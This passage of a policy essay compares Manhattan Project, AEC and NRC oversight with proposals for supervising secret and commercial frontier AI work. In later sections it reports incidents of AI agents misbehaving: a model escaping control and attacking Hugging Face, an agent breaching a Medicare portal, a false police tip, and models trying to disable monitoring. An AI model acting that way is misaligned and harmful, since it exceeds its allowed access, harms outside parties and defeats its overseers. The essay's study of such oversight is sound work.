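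Their proposal to use Limited Access Authorizations more widely would need new rules. These permits let some non-citizens see classified information, but under current rules they do not cover top secret information or Restricted Data. If Congress put model weights in a category like Restricted Data, many of the people who build the models could not legally work on them.

Birthplace would have been a poor test at Los Alamos. Three of the four known spies there were born in New York, while Fermi, Bethe, Teller and Szilard, without whom the bomb would have taken longer, were all born abroad. But this is a small sample, and the spies of that war acted mostly out of belief. Employees can also be pressured through their relatives, and that risk does depend on where the relatives live. The employee under pressure is the best source of information about it, but one who expects to be fired for reporting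 a threat to a parent in China has a strong reason to hide it. A company could instead promise to move such a person to less sensitive work on full pay.

Driving people out can also help the rival directly. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his US security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The US government kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its missiles. An AI researcher who left in similar circumstances would take years of experience with them, and export controls would not cover most of it.

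### Protecting staff who report a danger

*America's Superintelligence Project* also cites researchers whose managers had dismissed security concerns, and one who said companies were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he wrote a memo criticising its security. The company said he had leaked information. Outsiders cannot easily tell a leak from a warning in such a case, and a stricter secrecy system would make this harder.

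One of the paper's recommendations would weaken these employees further. It is an executive order that would let AI companies dismiss people based on background checks without facing lawsuits for wrongful termination. A manager who wanted to get rid of a critic could then ask for a new check and use anything it found as grounds for dismissal.

Existing protections leave gaps. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer outside the safety team may not have the same protection. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the country, even when the danger they report breaks no law, which is true of much of what worries AI researchers.

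A clearance system would make even a good whistleblower law difficult to use. An employee could not show secret evidence to a journalist, and could show it to a lawyer or congressional aide only if that person had the right clearance. Congress should therefore decide who may receive classified warnings before it requires any clearances. It should also limit vetting to people who can copy weights or who know the few methods worth stealing. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough.

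If the company suspected an employee of spying, it could suspend their access at once but should keep paying them. A panel outside the company and the agency running the programme would give written reasons for its decision within a few weeks, and a cleared lawyer could see the evidence on the employee's behalf. If the employee had recently raised a safety concern, the company would have to show that it would have suspended their access anyway. The company would occasionally pay a spy for a month, but the spy would have no access to the weights during that time, and employees who had only criticised the company would keep their jobs.

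## Who should oversee a secret programme

The Franck report and Szilard's petition stayed inside the Manhattan Project because almost nobody outside it could act on them. In Congress, four committee chairmen approved the project's funding, which officials had hidden in several agencies' budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The chairmen kept the secret well, but as busy politicians they could hardly judge what Groves was doing. After the war Congress created stronger checks, which had real influence over what the programme built but for decades failed to protect the people who worked in the weapons plants or lived near them.

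### How civilians took over from the Army

The War Department drafted the first bill for peacetime control, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It provided for a part-time commission and a full-time administrator. Civilians could fill all these posts, but serving officers could hold them too, so the bill's reputation as a plan for military rule is only partly fair. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, Oppenheimer with some misgivings, while many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge complained about it. They wanted to exchange scientific information freely again now that the war was over.

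President Truman supported the bill until the White House noticed how little control it gave him. He could hardly have removed the administrator or the commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service. So part of the objection was that the new body would answer to nobody, whether its members were military or civilian.

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill on 20 December 1945. It put a commission of five full-time civilians in charge and let the president dismiss them. Groves thought the bill weak on security and opposed giving civilians custody of the bombs. The Senate added a Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed forces could appeal disputes with the commission to the president. Some members of Congress disliked what Representative Clare Boothe Luce called the "vast dictatorial domestic powers" the bill gave five people.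 That unease helps explain why Congress set up its own powerful committee to oversee the commission.

| Check | Members | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| AEC commissioners | Five civilians whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed | Ran the plants and laboratories and controlled nuclear information |
| General Advisory Committee | Nine outsiders, mostly scientists, whom the president appointed | Saw secret work and advised the AEC on it |
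| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five from one party in each group | Wrote atomic laws and questioned the AEC while decisions were pending |

Civilian control did not restrain the American nuclear build-up. The stockpile grew from nine weapons in 1946 to about 18,000 in 1960 under civilian commissioners, because the armed forces said how many they wanted and presidents agreed. Presidents also moved most of the weapons into military custody in those years. Putting a secret AI programme under a civilian department would therefore establish who gives the orders, but somebody else would still have to check them.

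### What scientific advice achieved in 1949

After the first Soviet test, the AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb. The committee met at the end of October 1949. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*, the members present unanimously advised against the programme, and three of the five AEC commissioners agreed.

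The committee's members supported ordinary atomic bombs, and in the same report the General Advisory Committee (1949) complained that the AEC was not producing enough fissile material for them. It also gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. The members objected to the hydrogen bomb because its power had no upper limit, so its main use would be to destroy large cities. Six of them said the United States should never build one. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted to ask other countries first to renounce it too. They called its practical effect "almost one of genocide", in a passage the Nuclear Museum quotes.

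The commissioners passed the question to Truman, telling him in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* that it could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee, argued the other way in a letter he called easily the longest he had ever sent the president. Truman then consulted the secretaries of state and defence and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal. Their final meeting with him, on 31 January 1950, took about seven minutes. He announced that day that the AEC would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

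The advice may well have been sound. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975) that the committee had been basically right. He argued that the United States could have continued theoretical work and waited. If American aircraft had then detected the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, a large programme would have started with a better scientific base and broader support. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Sakharov's view counts heavily against the pledge Fermi and Rabi wanted, but much less against York's argument, which allows for the Soviet Union going ahead.

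The committee ensured that the president saw the case against the project before he decided, which Franck's group had not managed in 1945. But it had no power to delay the project, and it could not appeal to the public because its report stayed secret until 1974. The public first heard of the dispute only because Senator Johnson mentioned the bomb on television. Oppenheimer's opposition later became one of the charges at his clearance hearing, which gave future advisers a reason to be less frank.

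### The committee that became a partner

Congress gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy powers that no permanent joint committee has had since. All bills on atomic energy went to it, and the same members later settled differences between the House and Senate versions. It averaged about 20 staff at a time when the law limited most committees to ten. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and from 1951 the AEC had to submit certain decisions to it 30 days before acting on them.

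Committee members used these powers mainly to make the AEC do more. They pressed it to expand the weapons programme, build the first nuclear submarine despite the Navy's doubts, and speed up work on power reactors. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, whose 1961 study the Congressional Research Service draws on, thought the country would almost certainly have spent substantially less on atomic energy without the committee. They attributed much of the committee's strength to a "positive sense of mission".

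Other members of Congress could not easily disagree, because they lacked the information. Senator Stuart Symington had served for many years on the Armed Services Committee and sat on Foreign Relations, but he did not know how many nuclear weapons the country had or where they were until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. He was then shocked by how closely its staff worked with the Navy's nuclear programme.

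The committee did object when the AEC kept secrets from it. Senator Clinton Anderson fought the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, for years over withheld information, and when Strauss left in 1958, the committee got assurances from his successor before confirming him. But access to secrets helps only if overseers want to find problems. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after the campaign group Common Cause had called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

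In 2004 the 9/11 Commission nevertheless recommended the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for overseeing intelligence. The House and Senate intelligence committees already had the same right to be "fully and currently informed", in the same words, yet the Commission considered their oversight dysfunctional. The Joint Committee also worked in unusually easy conditions, since the same party always controlled both chambers at any given time and few other members knew much about the subject. Neither condition is likely to hold for AI.

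### One agency as promoter and judge

The AEC was supposed to build weapons, encourage nuclear power and protect the public from both. The conflict between these duties first showed over fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions. In 1953 more than 4,000 sheep died in Utah and Nevada after tests upwind, and the AEC blamed malnutrition and other causes. Ranchers sued and lost, but in 1982 the same judge concluded that government witnesses had deceived him. An appeals court overturned that ruling.

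In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat and on more than 200 Marshall Islanders. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the islanders appeared to him "well and happy". Many of the people from Rongelap, the worst-hit island, later developed thyroid tumours. The commission was badly placed to warn the public about the tests because it also had to persuade them to accept more.

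The same problem arose in the civilian programme with Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit. In 1956 the AEC's own safety advisers reported that they lacked enough information to be confident it could operate safely. The AEC approved construction anyway and tried to keep the advice private. Anderson objected, and in 1957 Congress established the safety advisers' role in law and required the AEC to publish their reports on reactor applications. The reactor partly melted in 1966 when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, though it released little radioactivity.

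By the early 1970s the argument had moved to the emergency systems meant to flood an overheating reactor with water. In small-scale tests in Idaho, much of the water had failed to reach the core. At hearings that lasted more than a year, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified to doubts that its managers had played down. Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave reactor licensing to the NRC. It did so partly because of safety concerns and partly because the oil embargo of 1973 had created demand for an agency that would research every kind of energy.

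The split left the weapons plants secret and without an outside regulator. Their new owners, eventually the Department of Energy, still made most of the safety rules, checked compliance and paid the contractors according to output. Civilian plants got an outside regulator and public hearings, which allows a rough comparison within one country. The weapons plants ended up far more contaminated, partly because dissolving fuel to extract plutonium produces much more liquid waste than running a reactor. But the difference in supervision helps explain why the contamination went on for so long.

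### What self-regulation allowed

On 2 December 1949 operators at Hanford began dissolving reactor fuel that had cooled for about 16 days instead of the usual three months or so, and let the gases escape unfiltered. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The experiment, now known as the Green Run, released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid, compared with about 20 curies in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Nobody warned the neighbours, who learned of it in 1986 when the Energy Department released some 19,000 pages of records.

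Hanford's routine operations released far more, over 700,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1957. The effect on health is disputed. A large federal study that ended in 2002 found no more thyroid disease among people with higher estimated doses, but the researchers had to reconstruct those doses decades later. Secrecy made it hard for residents to avoid any harm at the time or to prove it later.

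Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of warheads. On 6 June 1989 more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for environmental crimes. They could do this because a court had ruled in 1984 that federal hazardous waste law applied to weapons sites. In that case, about mercury at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, the Energy Department had argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it.

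The operator, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and was fined $18.5 million, less than the government had paid it in bonuses for running the plant. Members of the grand jury wanted to charge individuals, including Energy Department officials, but prosecutors refused and a judge kept most of the jury's report sealed. The plant never made warhead cores again. Although nobody went to prison, an outside police force had stopped dangerous practices that the department's own inspectors had tolerated.

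Some government doctors also experimented on patients. Between 1945 and 1947 researchers injected 18 people with plutonium to learn how much the body excretes, mostly without telling them what it was. In an April 1947 memo, an AEC official opposed releasing documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified several of the patients. In January 1994 President Clinton set up a committee, which reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Many used harmless traces of radioactive material. In some cases, officials had kept records secret mainly to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

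Every year since 2019, the Energy Department's accounts have put its total future clean-up costs at more than $500 billion. Its 2025 estimate for Hanford alone ran from $364 billion to $589 billion. Poor oversight also contributed to the width of that range, because the people who buried the waste did not always record what it contained.

### How well the remedies worked

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a panel of five experts from outside the Energy Department who inspect its weapons sites. The board can enter plants, demand documents and hold hearings, but it cannot fine anyone or close a building. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them.

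The board can only advise, but publicity has often been enough to make the department act. In 1994 the board warned that plutonium left over when weapons production stopped was stored in unsafe liquids and containers, and the department began to stabilise it. In 2011 the board found that managers at Hanford's unfinished waste treatment plant discouraged staff from raising safety concerns. The department disputed the finding at first, but its own reviewers later reported similar problems. In 2018 the department issued an order limiting the board's access to sites and information. The board had to rely on Congress, which strengthened its right of access the following year.

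States and courts have had more force, although outsiders can more easily make a programme admit a problem than solve it. Since 1989 a binding agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency and Washington State has set deadlines for cleaning up Hanford, and in 1992 Congress let states fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste law. But Hanford did not begin turning its tank waste into glass until October 2025, a quarter of a century after the first deadline.

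In 1995 an official committee recommended that an outside regulator take over nuclear safety at nearly all of the Department of Energy's sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried the idea at a few of them, and the department dropped it in 1999.

### Whether recent orders undo the 1974 division

On 23 May 2025 President Trump told the energy secretary to approve at least three private test reactors, with the goal of starting them by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy had until then mostly regulated a handful of reactors on government land, but it now also authorises private ones elsewhere. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that officials had cut more than 750 pages from the department's safety and security orders, leaving about a third of the original pages, and had shared the new versions with the companies but not the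 public. Officials replaced seven security directives, which totalled over 500 pages, with a single 23-page order.

Experts outside the administration think some of the changes are worth considering. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, told Brumfiel it was reasonable to rethink the rule that operators keep radiation as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can, because some have applied it too strictly. She still wanted a public discussion first. The department published the rules a month after the report, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). It had also excluded the reactors from a law that usually required a public assessment of possible accidents (Michigan Public, 2026).

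The organisation of the reviews resembles the old AEC most closely. About 30 department experts, with a dozen on loan from the NRC, were reviewing 11 designs from ten companies. Each company also had a "Concierge Team" whose members reported directly to the energy secretary and worked to speed up its application. A department lawyer told executives that the job was to "make sure that the government is no longer a barrier". nuclear-news' *If you’re already afraid, just wait until you hear about Manhattan Project* (2026) notes that Secretary Wright used to sit on the board of Oklo, one of the chosen companies.

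The Department of Energy (2026) reports that four reactors had reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by the July deadline. The fourth did so at "zero power", producing almost no heat. Such a test can confirm the physics of the core, but it provides little evidence about whether the cooling would work in an accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still licenses every commercial power plant, so the 1974 division survives in law. But a rule it finalised on 22 October 2026, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, lets companies use the department's earlier authorisation as evidence that a design is safe. Companies must explain how that evidence meets the NRC's standards and address any changes to the design. The rule also cites the president's instruction that the NRC should not revisit risks the department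 has already addressed, so the agency meant to catch the department's mistakes would be under instruction not to look for them.

The 1974 law gives the NRC authority over demonstration reactors meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. The administration keeps the pilot reactors under the Energy Department by treating them as research, but the department's *Energy Department Announces New Pathway to Test Advanced Reactors* (2025) advertised the programme as a "fast track to commercial licensing". Congress could remove the ambiguity by deciding which agency should judge a reactor that serves both purposes. Meanwhile, the programme is growing. Patel's *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (2026) reports that 13 more reactor and fuel projects joined a related scheme in August. The orders have left the division between promoter and regulator in place, but they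 have moved part of the safety judgement back to the promoter without a vote in Congress.

### Who should watch a secret AI programme

A secret AI programme would need overseers with clearances from its first day, because nobody else could tell that it had a problem. Members of both parties on at least two committees in each chamber of Congress should have full access, so that no single group can monopolise the facts as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. They would need their own technical staff. A small panel of scientists should also be able to run its own tests on the models. Its members should not hold shares in the companies involved. This rule would exclude many of the best-qualified people, so the panel would have to recruit from universities and the national laboratories.

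More clearances mean more chances of a leak. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper on the hydrogen bomb, which had come from the Joint Committee's staff, on an overnight train. But the spies who did the most damage worked inside the Manhattan Project. Overseers of an AI programme rarely need copies of model weights or the details of a training method, so they could read reports and watch tests at a secure site without removing any material.

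Deciding who could stop the programme is harder. The General Advisory Committee had no power to do so, and the Joint Committee usually did not want to. Congress could let an outside safety board halt a training run or the use of a model for 30 days. Only the president could lift the halt, personally and in writing, with a copy to the committees. A president determined to go ahead could still do so, as Truman did. But the board would have gained time for a proper argument, and an official who only wanted to meet a deadline could not overrule it.

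Congress cannot revive the Joint Committee's way of blocking decisions, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress may not overturn executive actions without passing a law. It can still require the programme to notify it and wait before acting. It can also provide money in stages, so that a much larger training run needs a new vote. The law would have to define these stages in advance. The hydrogen bomb was a distinct project that someone had to propose to the president, but a model can become more dangerous through a series of improvements, none of which looks like a decision for the White House. The law could require approval before the programme reaches a set amount of training compute or lets a model direct its own further development.

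One department should not both promote AI and judge its safety. The Energy Department's laboratories should keep testing models for nuclear dangers, but the official who decides whether a model is safe enough should not report to the energy secretary, whose department also runs the Genesis Mission. Experts can move between agencies, so a separate body need not lack expertise, which is the usual objection to creating one. The NRC began with staff from the AEC, and in 2025 it lent some of its own staff to the Energy Department.

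A regulator's legal separation from the programme it oversees may not last. President Trump fired the NRC's former chairman, Christopher Hanson, in 2025, and the orders on test reactors were issued as normal presidential instructions. A law on secret AI work should therefore not rely on one independent body. It should state that ordinary criminal, environmental and research-consent laws apply inside the programme, and give investigators from another department the clearances to enforce them. Otherwise the department in charge could claim an exemption, as the Energy Department did for its weapons plants.

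## How to license and inspect private operators

Private companies develop most frontier AI and sell it to the public, much as private companies own most American nuclear power plants and sell the electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether those plants may run, keeps inspectors inside them and can order them to shut down. In 2026 AI companies started letting outside inspectors in, and the government started influencing which models they released. So far this oversight depends on agreements a company can end, or on powers Congress granted for other purposes.

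### How the NRC controls a plant

A company that wants to build a reactor can apply for a construction permit first and an operating licence later or, since 1989, for both at once. Its application includes a safety analysis, often thousands of pages long, that describes the accidents the plant must survive and shows how it would do so. The NRC may grant a licence only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger the public. If opponents contest the application at a hearing, the company has the burden of proof, so a gap in the evidence counts against the application.

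The first operating licence lasts up to 40 years and contains numerical limits on how the plant may run. If part of the emergency cooling system fails, for example, operators may have 72 hours to repair it before they must start shutting down. Operators need approval to change equipment unless a written evaluation shows that the change would raise the risk or consequences of an accident at most minimally.

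The NRC normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site. Its rules require operators to give them "unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors cannot own shares in the companies they inspect, and they normally move to another site within seven years. The NRC publishes most of the inspectors' findings, except on security. Operators pay for this oversight through fees, recently more than $5 million per reactor each year, but they cannot choose their inspectors or withhold the money after a bad report.

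The agency can also halt a plant's operation or construction. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. In 1982 it halted construction at Zimmer, near Cincinnati, because the builders could not show that their work met quality standards. The owners converted the nearly finished plant to burn coal.

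Operators must telephone the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of many lesser events. They must then file a written report within 60 days. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why small events matter. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wanted to warn other customers, but no clear warning had reached Three Mile Island by 28 March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open there. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

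### Peer ratings and shared insurance

After the accident, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executives hear one another's grades at an annual meeting. The companies' mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, considers the grades when it sets premiums. The reports are not public, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold copies that INPO had given it voluntarily.

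The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one company's plant could close everyone's. He found that peer pressure depended on the NRC. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years without much effect. Its criticism helped push out the company's top managers only after the NRC had shut the plant.

AI companies have less reason to be open with one another than power companies did in 1979. Power companies mostly had regional monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by sharing a tip on valve maintenance. AI companies compete for the same customers, and one company's method may be what another needs. An AI version of INPO could still share accounts of accidents and near misses, which reveal less than training methods do.

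The Price-Anderson Act makes private nuclear plants insure each other, while the government covers accidents at its own laboratories' sites. Each private site carries $500 million in private insurance. If claims exceed that, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16 billion. Above that, Congress decides who pays. The law has been generous to the industry, since compensation after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the US total. Congress extended the scheme in 2024 to the end of 2065.

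One study that Hatz reviews proposes nuclear liability law as a model for AI catastrophes. The figures would need to change, because if six AI companies each owed $166 million, the pool would hold only $1 billion. Matching the nuclear total would take about $2.7 billion from each, which companies of this size could afford. A pool would also give each company a financial reason to care how carefully its rivals work. Insurers would object that they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price. They had no record of reactor accidents in 1957 either, and Congress at first added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million they would offer.

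### Safer plants and the dispute over cost

No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Plants produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% or more for most of this century. Inspectors, INPO and better training probably all helped, but so did the financial incentive to avoid shutdowns, because a plant earns nothing while it is shut. An AI company has a weaker financial incentive to prevent accidents, since it can keep selling a model after one of its agents has broken into a website.

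Even with resident inspectors at a plant, a regulator can miss serious damage or delay acting on a suspected problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February. The agency's inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

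Critics say the NRC has made plants too slow and expensive to build. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, spent more than $500 million getting its first design through a review of about three and a half years. After Three Mile Island, new requirements also forced companies to redo work on plants already under construction. But in a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising labour. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, received their licence in 2012 but finished about seven years late, at more than twice the expected cost. Their builders started with incomplete designs, and the main contractor went bankrupt.

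The criticism is therefore partly right, and delay would matter more for AI. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, a period in which an AI company may replace its best model several times.

### Who can inspect AI companies

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

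This form of licensing lacks most of what makes the NRC's tolerable to a company or useful to the public. The NRC publishes its standards, explains its decisions and can be taken to court. The administration was still refusing to release information about its AI framework in November, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. But the 19 days when two models were unavailable show that the government can act quickly when it wants to.

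Inspection has developed separately, through company promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving "employee-like access" to staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six of them have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions in set categories. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access", 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* adds that Anthropic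 decides what falls within the categories.

The first results came on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Redactions weaken METR because publishing is its only power. The NRC also keeps trade secrets out of its reports, but it can act on what its inspectors have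 seen.

Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He is right about the authority. But METR is more independent of Anthropic financially than he suggests it is socially, since it takes no payment from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) ("Anthropic opens employee-like access to outside AI monitors"). It has also published a finding that Anthropic probably did not welcome. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

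OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

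Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides whether to grant more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September.

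The restriction on internal models matters because a model can cause harm before it is released. In summer 2026 an OpenAI model that had escaped control attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Similarly, NRC inspectors visit building sites because nobody can check the steel inside a wall after the concrete has set.

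The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September, extends outside review to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reports, and no settled way to fund evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and the NRC would not accept an inspector with that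 kind of financial interest.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and give the government explicit power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards for developers to meet. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. None had become law by early December.

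| Arrangement | Can inspectors enter? | Can they publish? | Can they stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Yes, by law | Yes, apart from security and trade secrets | Yes |
| INPO | Yes, by membership | No | No, but poor grades can raise premiums |
| June order and export controls | No, companies supply models | The framework itself is secret | Yes, through export controls |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, while Anthropic agrees | Yes, after redactions | No |
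| OpenAI's four assessors | Only within an agreed scope | Yes, with more limits | No |
| Auditors under the Accord | As each contract allows | As each contract allows | No |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR bills | Government would evaluate models | Under public-records law, which protects trade secrets | Yes, the government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI draft | Yes, by law | Same | Same |

The Commerce Department promotes American industry and exports, so placing the new regulator there would risk repeating the AEC's conflict of interest between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. An independent commission would avoid that conflict.

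### What a duty to report would have changed

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, mostly from May or June.

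California's 2025 frontier AI law already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery. But its definition covers mainly deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so neither the Medicare breach nor the false tip would clearly qualify. The NRC's list is much broader and includes events that hurt nobody. The AI equivalent would include any unauthorized access to an outside computer system and any attempt by a model to disable its monitoring. Hatz cites a study recommending that developers settle in advance which events count, which removes the temptation to exclude embarrassing ones later.

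A disclosure deadline of a few days would have given Australian officials most of the summer to check what the agent had seen. It might also have helped Anthropic, which suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations only in October. If OpenAI had disclosed its June breach promptly, other companies would have had a reason to review their agents' access before July, much as a warning from Davis-Besse might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island.

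A reporting deadline has no effect, however, until the company knows that something has happened. Reactor operators can hardly overlook an emergency shutdown, but an AI company running thousands of agents can miss a web form that one of them filled in. AI companies should therefore have to keep complete logs and search them, and inspectors should sample the logs themselves. They should also have to tell the victim directly, because a regulator in Washington is not responsible for protecting patients' records in Australia.

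### Whether a model can have a licence

Belfield proposes phasing in something close to nuclear licensing. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a "safety case" as reactor operators do, and eventually need approval before training and again before release. Inspectors would visit data centres to look for undeclared runs. To make inspection less intrusive, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that a chip is running an undeclared computation, but the auditor learns nothing about what the computation is.

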